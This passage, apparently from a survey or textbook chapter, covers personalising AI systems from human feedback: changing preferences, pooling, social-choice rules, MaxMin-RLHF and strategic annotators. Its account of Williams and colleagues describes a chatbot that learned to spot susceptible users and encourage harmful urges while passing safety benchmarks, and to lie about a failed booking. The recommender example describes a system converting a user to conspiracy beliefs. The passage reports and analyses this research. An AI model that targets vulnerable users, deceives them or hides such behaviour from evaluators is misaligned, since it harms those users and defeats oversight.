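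The developer can predict Ana's next choice without settling on one explanation. The chance that she contradicts the model again is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 61%, up from 27.5%.

If Ana contradicts the model again on a similar question, the chance of noise falls to 4%. But a wrong type remains four times as likely as a change, because the contradictions are equally likely under both explanations. Only older answers can distinguish them. Suppose Ana had earlier given three answers that fit the model, and the initial 0.20 probability of a wrong type did not account for them. Someone assigned the wrong type would give three such answers with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and someone whose type was right at the time with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. With these answers included, the chances after one contradiction are 1.5% for a wrong type, 34% for a change and 64% for noise. A second contradiction would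 raise the chance of a change to 78%, while an answer that fits the model would lower it to 11%. The developer can also ask Ana for her reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend.

### Borrowing a rate of change

Ana's own history rarely contains enough changes to estimate the 0.05 monthly chance of change, so the developer can estimate it from other users. Suppose the developer has followed them for a total of 600 months and seen 30 changes, a rate of 5% per month. The chance that Ana's preferences have changed is then 5% if she last confirmed them a month ago, and 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% if she last confirmed them six months ago.

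Using this rate for Ana assumes that she changes as other people do. But the 5% average could also come from a fifth of users changing at 20% per month and the rest at 1.25%. The next table shows the same calculation for a single contradiction after one month, with the initial chance of a wrong type still at 0.20.

| Ana's monthly rate of change | Wrong type | Changed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
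| 5% (borrowed) | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 20% | 42% | 42% | 16% |

If Ana's preferences change quickly, the developer puts the chance that they have changed at 15% when it should be 42%, and so keeps training on preferences she no longer has. If they change slowly, the developer is too ready to discard answers that are still accurate, and she has to give more feedback to replace them.

Partial pooling also works for rates of change. Suppose the population rate of 5% per month gets as much weight as 20 months of Ana's own history, which would include one change at that rate. If she then changes three times in 10 months, her estimated rate is (1 + 3)/(20 + 10) ≈ 13% per month, between the population's 5% and her own 30%. If she doesn't change at all in those 10 months, her estimated rate is 3.3%.

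A borrowed rate of preference change will be too high if the developer counted noisy answers as changes. It may also stop applying when the developer releases a new system.

### Letting old answers fade

For gradual change, the developer can give recent choices more weight and fit r by maximising

Σᵢ γ^(ageᵢ) log σ(r(Aᵢ) − r(Bᵢ)),

where ageᵢ is the number of choices the person has made since comparison i, and γ is between 0 and 1. With a long history and γ = 0.9, answers from before a sudden change still carry 35% of the weight after ten new ones. With γ = 0.78, they carry 8%, but the model then rests on fewer answers and is noisier.

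The best γ depends on how fast the person's preferences drift compared with how noisy their ratings are. Suppose Ana rates one reply a week, her ratings scatter around her true mean by 20 points, and that mean moves at random by about 5 points a week. The best running estimate gives 22% of the weight to her latest rating and counts each earlier rating 0.78 times as much as the one after it (γ = 0.78). If her mean moves by only 2 points a week, the best γ is about 0.90. Swapping these two values of γ raises the expected squared error by about 50% in both cases, from 88 to 133 when her mean moves by 5 points a week and from 38 to 56 when it moves by 2.

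*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tracks gradual change in what shoppers want from summaries of product reviews. Each user has a set of weights, adding up to 1, on aspects such as durability and value for money. When a user rates a summary higher than they usually do, the system raises the weights of the aspects that the summary emphasised. It keeps every weight slightly above zero so that a faded interest can grow back. Roy and colleagues measure change by adding up the absolute changes in the weights. Someone who moves 0.6 of their weight from durability to value has a total of 1.2, whether in one jump or in sixty small steps.

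In the human study, people preferred summaries tailored to a scenario over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. This supports tailoring, but the tests of how well the system adapts over time used simulated feedback.

### Comparisons within a few seconds

People's standards can shift while they watch a system learn. A person might praise a robot for exploring at first and later expect it to go straight to the goal. If Ana scores two moves 0.6 and 0.4 early on, and later scores two moves of the same respective quality 0.1 and −0.1, a model fitted to the raw scores will learn to rank the worse early move (0.4) above the better late one (0.1).

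*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this by comparing only behaviour that a person scored within the same few seconds. Fifty people watched agents play three games and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. Each comparison window holds 10 scored clips, about 5 seconds of feedback, which gives 45 pairs. A pair counts as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the range. A separate Bradley-Terry model then learns from each person's pairs. In the example, Ana's early and late windows give the same preference.

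The method assumes that a person's standard is stable within each window. It corrects for changes in strictness between windows, but it cannot reconcile windows where the person wants opposite things. If Ana prefers exploring to heading for the goal in the first minute and the reverse in the ninth, one reward function fitted to both windows will average the two preferences. To capture her current preferences, a developer would still have to give the later windows more weight.

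Ji and Chen's evidence that standards shift is also indirect. They plotted clips so that similar ones lay close together and found that neighbouring clips often had very different scores, most clearly in the two longer games. Someone whose standards never changed could produce the same pattern by scoring inconsistently.

They also tried a version that relabels the pairs by a vote among the personal models. In the more complex tasks, it outperformed rewards designed by experts. The vote pools people again, which suits their aim of training one agent after the people have left, but it loses the differences that a personal model is meant to preserve.

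### Users who switch type

When a system uses one user's feedback to make recommendations to others of the same type, a change in that user's preferences can also make the others' recommendations worse. Suppose Ana and Ben both liked thrillers, and Ana switches to romances. A system that still groups them together will start recommending romances to Ben.

Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, study this problem for a recommender with a fixed set of types. Users can switch type at any time, but the developer must know an upper limit on how often any one of them will. The algorithm works in batches:

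1. At the start of a batch, recommend the same random items to everyone and group users who agree on enough of them.
2. Mostly recommend what other users in the same group liked, with occasional random items to learn about more of the catalogue.
3. At random moments, repeat the grouping test and compare the new groups with the original ones.
4. Stop giving group-based recommendations to anyone who has moved, and leave them out of later tests, until the next batch starts with everyone again.

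The limit on switches determines how often to test. With a limit of 4 switches in 10,000 steps and 25 items per test, a test starts about once every 250 steps. Raising the limit to 16 switches doubles how often tests start. Setting the limit too high wastes recommendations on tests, while setting it too low lets changes go unnoticed for longer.

Step 4 doesn't distinguish between a person who has changed and one whom the algorithm grouped wrongly at first. This is sensible while the developer doesn't know which has happened. It may also help explain why, on real datasets, Huleihel and colleagues' algorithm outperformed static ones even when preferences did not change, which surprised them.

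The model assumes that people switch between existing groups. If Ana comes to want something that no group wants, there is no right group to move her to.

### Corrections after the system acts

An assistant that asks only when it is unsure can miss a change in someone's preferences. If its notes list Coke as Ana's favourite drink, it has no reason to ask, so it keeps bringing Coke after she switches to Sprite.

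In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how many mistakes an agent makes when a person's preferences change. Suppose the preferences switch at most K times in T rounds, and the agent is never unsure. If it never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. If it updates on its first mistake after each switch, it makes at most K mistakes.

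The proof considers one switch at a random round out of T, with action 0 correct before the switch and action 1 correct from then on. Without corrections, the agent's observations don't depend on when the switch happens, so neither do its actions. By round t, the switch has happened with probability t/T, so action 0 is wrong with probability t/T and action 1 with probability 1 − t/T. Even an agent that always picks the action less likely to be wrong makes about T/4 mistakes on average. Over 100 rounds, that is about 25 mistakes, compared with one for an agent that learns from its first mistake.

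The result depends on two strong assumptions: that the person corrects the agent after a mistake, and that the correction identifies the right action. Real corrections are noisier. In the example where Ana's three earlier answers fit the model, one contradictory answer left a 64% chance that the model was still right, so an agent that rewrote its notes after every such answer would usually make them worse. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

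The other assumption is that the agent never asks about a preference when it is confident. An agent that checked a preference every ten rounds, however confident it was, would make at most nine mistakes after a switch. So the agent needs some feedback after the change, but it could get it by asking again.

Liang and colleagues tested four agents on simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. One set of tasks was fetching and placing household items, and the other was shopping. The table shows how often the agents succeeded without further feedback once they had been given a chance to learn the new preferences.

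| Agent | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Memory, takes corrections after acting | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Memory, does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, outdated memory was worse than none. The agent that only asked before acting had stopped asking because its notes seemed to answer the question. The test was severe because the researchers inverted the logic of each user's preferences. If a user changed only one habit, most of the notes would still be correct. In shopping, the same kind of agent did much better than one without memory, perhaps because it had learned less before the change and had fewer wrong notes to rely on.

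A correction can also reveal an exception to a preference that hasn't changed. In one of their examples, Kate usually wants Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. If the agent replaced "Coke" with "tea", it would be wrong whenever she wasn't sleepy. It should add the condition to its notes, which amounts to describing her cognitive state in more detail.

### Present or initial preferences

These methods can detect that someone has changed, but they can't determine whether the system should serve the new preferences, especially if the system caused the change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores each exposure to conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and 100 once influenced. If the recommender leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state at the next step. The example has the same mathematical structure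 as the personal trainer example, so he scores being left alone at 10 in his natural state and −100 when influenced.

Scoring by present preferences adds up the rewards given by R_θₜ, the person's reward function at each step. Scoring by initial preferences uses R_θ₀ at every step. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

| Bob at the start | Scored by | Always show the content | Never show it |
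|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Present preferences | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Natural | Initial preferences | −300 | 30 |
| Influenced | Present preferences | 300 | −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 |
| Influenced | Initial preferences | 300 | −300 |

If the recommender plans three or more steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, it will convert him even though he starts out hating the idea. Recommenders trained to maximise long-run clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment.

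Updating a personal model doesn't create this incentive on its own. If the system uses the latest scores to choose only its next action, it leaves natural Bob as he is. The incentive appears when the system plans several steps ahead and accounts for the later scores coming from a changed Bob. But planning only one step ahead can also cause harm. Clickbait gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

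Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If the developer first measures his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, and would make him one again if he recovered by chance. Measuring again later may not help, since the influenced Bob would ask for more of the same. This objective can also lead the system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. The system encourages him to become one, and keeps him at it after he has come to dislike it, because it still scores by his initial preferences.

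Carroll and colleagues argue that a defender of present preferences can justify converting Bob by the 100 per step he gains from the content only if the two Bobs' scores are comparable and it makes sense to add them. If natural Bob knew how the system would use his scores, he could report −10,000 to prevent his conversion, and influenced Bob could respond by reporting an even larger number in favour of it.

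Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob, even though the two examples have identical states, actions and rewards. Any rule based only on these must treat both cases alike, so the developer must also judge which changes are acceptable.

### When the system can tell who is susceptible

Bob's rewards also show why personalisation can make influence more dangerous. Suppose 10% of people convert as soon as they see the content, while everyone else never converts and scores each exposure at −100. Over ten steps, a convert's scores total 800, and those of someone the system leaves alone total 100.

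If a system has to treat everyone alike, showing the content would average 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −820 per person, so it shows the content to nobody and averages 100. If it can identify who is susceptible, it can show the content only to them and average 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 100 = 170. The extra 70 comes entirely from converting people who started out opposed.

A system without this knowledge may have a reason to acquire it. If it can detect who has converted, it could expose everyone once and continue only with the converts. This averages 71 over ten steps, which isn't worth it, but 261 over twenty, compared with 200 for leaving everyone alone.

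Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found such targeting in an experiment with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, to earn positive ratings from users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use. Most users rated good advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to act on their urges. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It did so even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

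The chatbot in this setting was trained on single replies, so it didn't need to plan far ahead. A user's immediate approval was enough to reward the harmful advice.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxicity did not detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's. Evaluators who sample real conversations can miss it too. If the chatbot misbehaves only with 2% of users, they need to read about 149 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one with such a user. They can check more efficiently by sending the same message with different user descriptions and comparing the replies.

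Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour, with mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a ticket-booking setting where the booking tool failed, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the failure and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

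A system trained on feedback from paid annotators is less able to target individuals. It usually knows nothing about who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. This protection weakens if annotators talk with the system and reveal things about themselves. Williams and colleagues expect targeted manipulation to be worse with a separate model for each user, but they did not test this. Their experiments used no real people, so they show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it happens in deployed systems.

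But treating everyone alike doesn't remove the danger. If more than about 61% of people were susceptible in the ten-step example, the system would gain by showing the content to everyone. With a pooled model, the developer can also miss the risk, as when the model estimated a 9% chance of conversion for people whose real chance was 90%. To protect susceptible people, the developer needs the same information that a system could use to exploit them.

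One option is to use that information to limit what the system may do. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that scores behaviour by present preferences but allows only behaviour that lets those preferences change as they would have without the system. With estimates of each person's susceptibility, the developer could apply this limit to each person separately. The limit would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

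## Choosing one behaviour for people who differ

When people read answers on their own phones, a city's information service can send short answers to those who like them and step-by-step instructions to those who need them. But a screen at the railway station has to show everyone the same answer, so however well the developer knows each person's preferences, they need a rule for turning those preferences into one behaviour.

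The same problem arises when a behaviour affects people other than the user. A system that ranks patients for a kidney transplant can't give every citizen the ranking they prefer, and an assistant that helps Ana write to her landlord also affects the landlord. Sometimes a developer chooses one behaviour for everyone only because it can afford to train and test one system but not thousands.

### Estimate first, then combine

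Suppose 60% of people value short answers (A) at 2 and step-by-step instructions (B) at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 4. The reward gaps match those in the earlier 60/40 example, so a pooled model scores A 0.14 higher than B. A screen that always shows the higher-scoring answer therefore shows A. A developer who estimates each group's rewards separately can compare showing A with the alternatives.

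| Rule | What people see | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, higher score always wins | A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Highest average reward | B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Coin toss | A half the time | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A randomly chosen person decides | A 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A two thirds of the time | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
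| Personal answers, on phones only | Each person's own favourite | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

If the screen shows A with probability p, the majority's expected reward is 2p and the minority's is 4(1 − p). Raising p helps the majority and hurts the minority, so the lottery that is best for the worst-off group is the one that gives both groups the same expected reward, at p = 2/3.

A developer who pools feedback gets the result in the first row without having chosen a rule. The fitted scores don't show that 40% of people get nothing, or that B would have a higher average. The city might still want to show A because it thinks a majority should decide, but it can't defend that choice without knowing it made one.

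A developer who knows who gave each answer can separate the two steps while keeping the ordinary training method. In this example, counting the majority's answers as 44% of the data instead of 60% would make the pooled model score B 0.4 higher than A, which is the true average gap. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A developer can reach any weighted average of people's preferences by reweighting individuals' answers on each question. If everyone's answers count equally, the model can fit at most one set of preferences exactly, whichever questions the developer asks more often.

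On phones, personal answers do much better than any single answer, even with many mistakes. If the developer gives a share e of each group the wrong option, the average is 2.8(1 − e). This is below the 1.6 from showing everyone B only when e exceeds 43%, and guessing at random would get 50% wrong. But a mistake about a minority user lowers the average twice as much as one about a majority user. If all the mistakes are about the minority, the advantage is gone once 30% of all users, or three quarters of the minority, get the wrong answer.

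### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Every average in the table assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, so the minority's 4 is twice the majority's 2. As noted earlier, people's choices can't confirm this. The minority may value B at only 2 but answer twice as consistently as the majority. In that case, showing everyone B would average 0.8 and showing everyone A would average 1.2, so A would be the better choice.

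The objection to all such averages is that there is no common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. We can observe that one person would give up more time or money for the instructions than another would, but the two may not value time and money equally. On this view, putting both people on one scale is a value judgement, and calling the result a measurement hides that judgement.

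To help the worst-off group, the developer has to know who is worse off as well as who gains more. The developer can't learn that from people's choices either, as the earlier example of Ana's and Ben's rewards showed. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards would leave its choices unchanged, but the screen would then show A five sixths of the time instead of two thirds.

One reply is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the example, A then averages 0.6 and B 0.4, so the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by having, or claiming, extreme preferences. But it also gives a mild liking for short answers as much weight as the needs of someone who can't find the platform without instructions.

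Another reply is that people make rough comparisons all the time, often with good evidence, though here that evidence has to come from outside the preference data. If the station's staff see that people given no instructions miss their trains, while people given long answers lose ten seconds, the city doesn't need an exact scale to decide which matters more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up rewards with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't answer the objection. It does count against the lottery that favours the worst-off, because a weighted sum can never rank a lottery above both of its options. Someone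 who thinks each group deserves a chance to get its way has to reject one of the axioms.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide and taking a majority vote both avoid the dispute, because they use only each person's favourite. For the same reason, neither method accounts for how much a person stands to lose.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies the rule of helping the worst-off group to language models. The developer sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model rᵤ to each group u. The system's behaviour π is then chosen to maximise

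minᵤ E[rᵤ] − λD(π ‖ π₀),

where E[rᵤ] is the average reward that group u gets from the system, and the penalty λD keeps it close to the original model π₀. In practice, the developer checks which group currently gets the lowest reward, trains the system on that group's reward model, and repeats. If the station's screen started with a coin toss, the majority would get 1 and the minority 2, so training would raise the share of A until both got 1.33 (ignoring the penalty).

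The outcome doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If the people who need instructions made up 1% of the population instead of 40%, the screen would still show A two thirds of the time. The other 99% would get 1.33 instead of 2, and the average would fall from 1.98 to 1.33. Supporters can accept this loss when the small group would otherwise suffer serious harm, but it is hard to justify when the groups differ only in taste.

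Small groups also supply little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated an experiment from the original MaxMin-RLHF work in which the system writes film reviews. The majority liked positive reviews and the minority liked concise ones. The minority's average score fell as its share fell from 20% to 1%, and was close to the majority's only at about 20%. So MaxMin-RLHF, which is supposed to protect the disadvantaged group, works worst when that group is small.

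Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so it is likely to be less accurate for a group that supplied few. The bound on the model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the bound for a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons is ten times as large as it would be if the group had supplied them all. If the estimates are poor, training meant to protect the worst-off group may protect a different one. Mukherjee and colleagues derive how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group, and this number grows roughly sixteenfold when their measure of the gap between groups halves.

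### Borrowing data for small groups

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the goal of MaxMin-RLHF but changes how the developer estimates the rewards. Group u's reward for response y to prompt x is

rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ · Fφ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a long list of numbers that a frozen language model computes, and the matrix F reduces it to K features that all groups share. Each group has its own weights wᵤ, which cannot be negative and add up to 1, so its reward function is a weighted average of K common ones. This is partial pooling, much like Barreto and colleagues' design but with groups in place of individuals.

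The developer fits F and all the weights together, using everyone's comparisons. The developer then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each group's estimated reward and trains the system for the worst-off group as before. To use this method, the developer must know each annotator's group or infer it by clustering.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, school mathematics problems and single-turn dialogue. Their main paper reports results for the first two, which used simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority liked concise ones, while the minority's score was based 70% on positivity and 30% on concision. For mathematics problems, the majority's score was based 80% on brevity and 20% on correctness, and the minority's 80% on teaching through guiding questions and 20% on correctness. The models were small. A version of GPT-2 wrote the reviews, and a 1.5-billion-parameter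 Qwen model solved the problems. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

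Systems trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF came closer to these scores when the minority was small. In mathematics with a 5% minority, its answers beat those of the system trained on the true rewards 25% of the time, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF. But when the minority reached 15% or 20%, separate reward models did better in mathematics, plausibly because those groups had enough data of their own and the shared features no longer fitted them well enough.

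The differences in mathematics may also be partly due to chance. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, even though it had less data about that minority, so results probably vary considerably between training runs. The reported margins of error, about 0.003, look too small to include that variation. These scores also don't show how much the majority lost.

Mukherjee and colleagues' error bound is too optimistic for very small groups. It depends on the size of the whole dataset and has no term for the group's own comparisons, which are the only evidence of the group's weights. A group that gave no answers could have any weights. Park and colleagues' bound for personal weights includes a term for the person's own comparisons, and other people's data can't reduce that term.

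### Between the average and the worst-off

A developer doesn't have to choose one extreme. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that score each response by

(1/a) log(average of exp(a rⱼ)),

where rⱼ is person j's reward for the response. As a approaches 0, the score approaches the average reward. As a becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest reward anyone gets. At a = −1, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.50, because B leaves more people with nothing. B wins only if a is above about −0.35, so even a modest concern for those who do badly changes the answer. The formula scores one response at a time, so it doesn't look for lotteries. At the extreme, A and B tie at 0, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would mix them.

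Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising the average reward subject to a floor under each person's reward. If the city requires at least 1 for everybody, the screen has to show A half the time, and the average is 1.4. The result is the same as if the city had given the majority a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6, since the two options then tie (0.8 × 2 = 0.4 × 4). The extra weight of 0.2 is also the rate at which the average falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.02. The highest possible floor is 1.33, where the rule becomes the same as maximising the reward of the worst-off group.

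They tried these rules on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment. Some annotators did worse than if the system had picked replies at random, whether it used the rule with the highest average, ordinary pooling or a random decider. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

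These results use estimated preferences, with 15 features for the chatbot replies. Someone who gave few answers can look extreme by chance, and a floor would then make the chosen behaviour worse for everyone else to protect a preference that nobody has. Shrinking each person's estimate before setting floors should reduce this risk, but it would also weaken protection for people whose preferences really are unusual.

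### Why pooling can reward exaggeration

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators answer honestly. If they know that their answers will affect a system that everyone uses, they may do better by answering strategically. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure what a system delivers and use this to show when answering strategically helps annotators.

Let x be the difference in features between two responses, and b the weights of the reward model. Suppose the system gives the first response with probability σ(x·b). Its *impact* is

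ψ(b) = E[(σ(x·b) − ½)x],

the average features that people get, compared with a coin toss between the responses. If bⱼ contains person j's own weights, that person's gain over a coin toss is bⱼ · ψ(b).

When a developer fits b to pooled choices, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero at the best fit. This gives E[(p(x) − σ(x·b))x] = 0, where p(x) is the share of people's choices for the first response. Rearranging gives the impact identity:

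ψ(b) = E[(p(x) − ½)x].

The pooled system therefore has the same average effect on everyone as one that picks a random annotator for each question and copies that person's answer. This holds only if each question comes up as often in use as in training and the system chooses in proportion to the fitted probabilities. The station's screen would then show A 53.6% of the time, giving the majority 1.07 and the minority 1.86. The average across everyone is 1.39, slightly below the 1.4 from a coin toss.

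Now suppose members of the majority choose A every time, instead of the 88% of the time that their real preferences imply. The screen then shows A 60.7% of the time, which raises the majority's reward to 1.21 and lowers the minority's to 1.57. The minority can hardly exaggerate in response, since it already chooses B 98% of the time. Exaggeration therefore shifts influence towards people with mild preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy, every annotator gains by exaggerating their preferences, and gains more the more they exaggerate. Repeating questions wouldn't expose the exaggeration, because it looks like careful answering.

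If everyone already picks their favourite every time, nobody can exaggerate any further. Pooling then has the same effect as letting a random person decide, and people do best by answering honestly. Lying did help in the earlier example of three options, where the majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The system there always produced the top-scoring option, so the lie did them no harm. In the impact model, the system sometimes has to choose between B and C, and the same lie would give them C more often even though they prefer B.

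A lone annotator can sometimes do far more damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that estimates each annotator's rewards separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their average. Suppose only the replies that suit Omar contain footnotes, and nobody cares about footnotes. If Omar pretends to care about them a great deal, no one else's preferences offset his, and the system picks the replies that suit him. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one such annotator can destroy nearly all the system's value to the group. They also show that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated. Estimating rewards separately before combining them makes the combination rule explicit, but it doesn't stop annotators from misreporting their preferences.

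### What honest reporting costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, any rule that makes honesty optimal for everyone will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average, however much data the developer has. The proof uses a classic voting result that, with three or more options, such a rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The rule can therefore do badly when that person disagrees with everyone else, or when both options are worthless to all.

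These are worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a random person decide can also lose almost all of the achievable gain, but in their four datasets it lost only a limited part, and less where larger majorities agreed. Honest reporting is also optimal if people vote separately on each question and an extra vote for an answer never hurts that answer. But votes don't show how strongly people prefer an answer, so in the station example a vote picks A.

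Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting weights to each annotator and using the median weight on each feature, with a cautious allowance for error. An extreme report can't move the median far. Annotators still have some incentive to lie, but the bound on this incentive halves when each annotator gives four times as many comparisons. The guarantee requires that the system can vary each feature independently. The median also differs from the average when preferences are lopsided, so here too the screen would show A.

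Park and colleagues use payments instead. Their annotators report probabilities, such as "60% for A", rather than single choices. In their example, the reports are combined by taking the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. One person honestly gives A 60%, and everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, so the combined probability of A is one third. If that person reports 87% (13/15) instead of 60%, the lowest figure for B falls to 13% and the combined probability of A rises to exactly 60%.

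To prevent this, their mechanism combines the reports P₁, …, P_N into the opinion q that has the smallest total distance from them. It then charges each person j the cost they impose on the others:

cⱼ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ d(Pᵢ, q) − min_s Σᵢ≠ⱼ d(Pᵢ, s).

The function d measures the distance between two opinions, and s ranges over every opinion that the others could have had without person j. Suppose Ana gives A 80%, two others each give it 20%, and d is the squared difference. Then q is the mean, 40%. Ana's distance from it is 0.16 and her charge is 0.08, so her total loss is 0.24. If she reports 100%, q rises to 47% and her distance falls to 0.11, but her charge rises to 0.14, so her total loss rises to 0.25.

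This works in general because Ana's distance plus her charge equals everybody's total distance from q, minus an amount she can't affect. The mechanism already minimises that total if she tells the truth. But annotators must care only about the distance between q and their own opinion, and value that distance in the same units as the charge. Somebody must also be able to collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest a government that taxes annotators or a company that adjusts their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical, and it is hard to imagine charging users for clicking on the reply they prefer.

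The mechanism doesn't stop people from colluding either. If two people believe 80% and a third believes 20%, each of the two loses 0.06 if both report honestly, but only 0.04 if both report 100%.

### When personal models remove the incentive

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal exactly when each person, in effect, gets their favourite item from a menu that their own report can't change. A fully personal model for Ana meets this condition if it learns only from her answers and affects only her. Her menu is everything the system can do, and lying would only get her something she likes less.

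Partial pooling brings back some of the incentive to exaggerate. In the earlier rating example, Ana's four ratings averaged 70, the population mean was 50, and the developer's best estimate for her was 60. If Ana is sure that her true mean is 70 and knows how the estimate works, she can rate everything 20 points higher to raise the estimate to 70. The incentive weakens as she gives more ratings, because the developer then relies less on other people's. With shared features, groups may also try to influence what the common part of the model learns.

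Personal models don't help when Ana's settings affect other people, because she then has a reason to misreport her preferences. They also don't help if the system changes what she wants. She might then exaggerate her present preferences to protect them from her future self, as in the example of Bob and the recommender.

### What should be personal and what common

The case for personalising as much as possible is strongest where only the user is affected. Nobody else loses if Ana gets short answers, and the developer doesn't have to compare her rewards with Ben's, because each gets the kind of answer they prefer. Giving both the same kind of answer would override one person's preference without benefiting anyone.

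The best argument for common behaviour, even in private matters, is that people benefit when others get the same answers they do. Neighbours can discuss the city's flood plan more easily if they have all read the same account of it. Suppose each person loses c points times the share of people who see a different answer. Personal answers then average 2.8 − 0.48c points, which is worse than showing everyone B if c is above 2.5. The value of c is probably near zero for the length of an answer, but it could be large for answers about election results or public health.

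Outsiders can also check a system more easily when it behaves the same way towards everyone, but using a single model doesn't guarantee that it will. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, one chatbot learned to treat 2% of its users differently.

Communities could also decide for themselves. Suppose 90% of people at one station prefer A and 70% at another, equally busy station prefer B. If each station shows its own favourite instead of both showing B, the average rises from 1.6 to 2.3, and the share of people who get nothing falls from 60% to 20%. The argument for this is that people who have to live with a behaviour together know most about its effects. But the remaining 20% are outvoted where they live, so they may still need a floor.

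Another option is to set common limits and let people choose within them, because some preferences harm people who have no say. B is worth 4 to each person who wants it, so allowing it does more harm than good if each use harms outsiders by more than 4. Dong and colleagues found that training on individual preferences can weaken safety, which is a reason to keep safety standards out of the personal part of the model.

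Deciding where the limits lie is hard because people disagree about that too. One user might see blunt medical advice as a matter of style and another as dangerous. Letting each user set the limits would defeat their purpose, so the developer needs a common rule here even if nearly everything else is personal. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. In Coyne's terms, those people need authority, which a larger pool of annotators doesn't supply.
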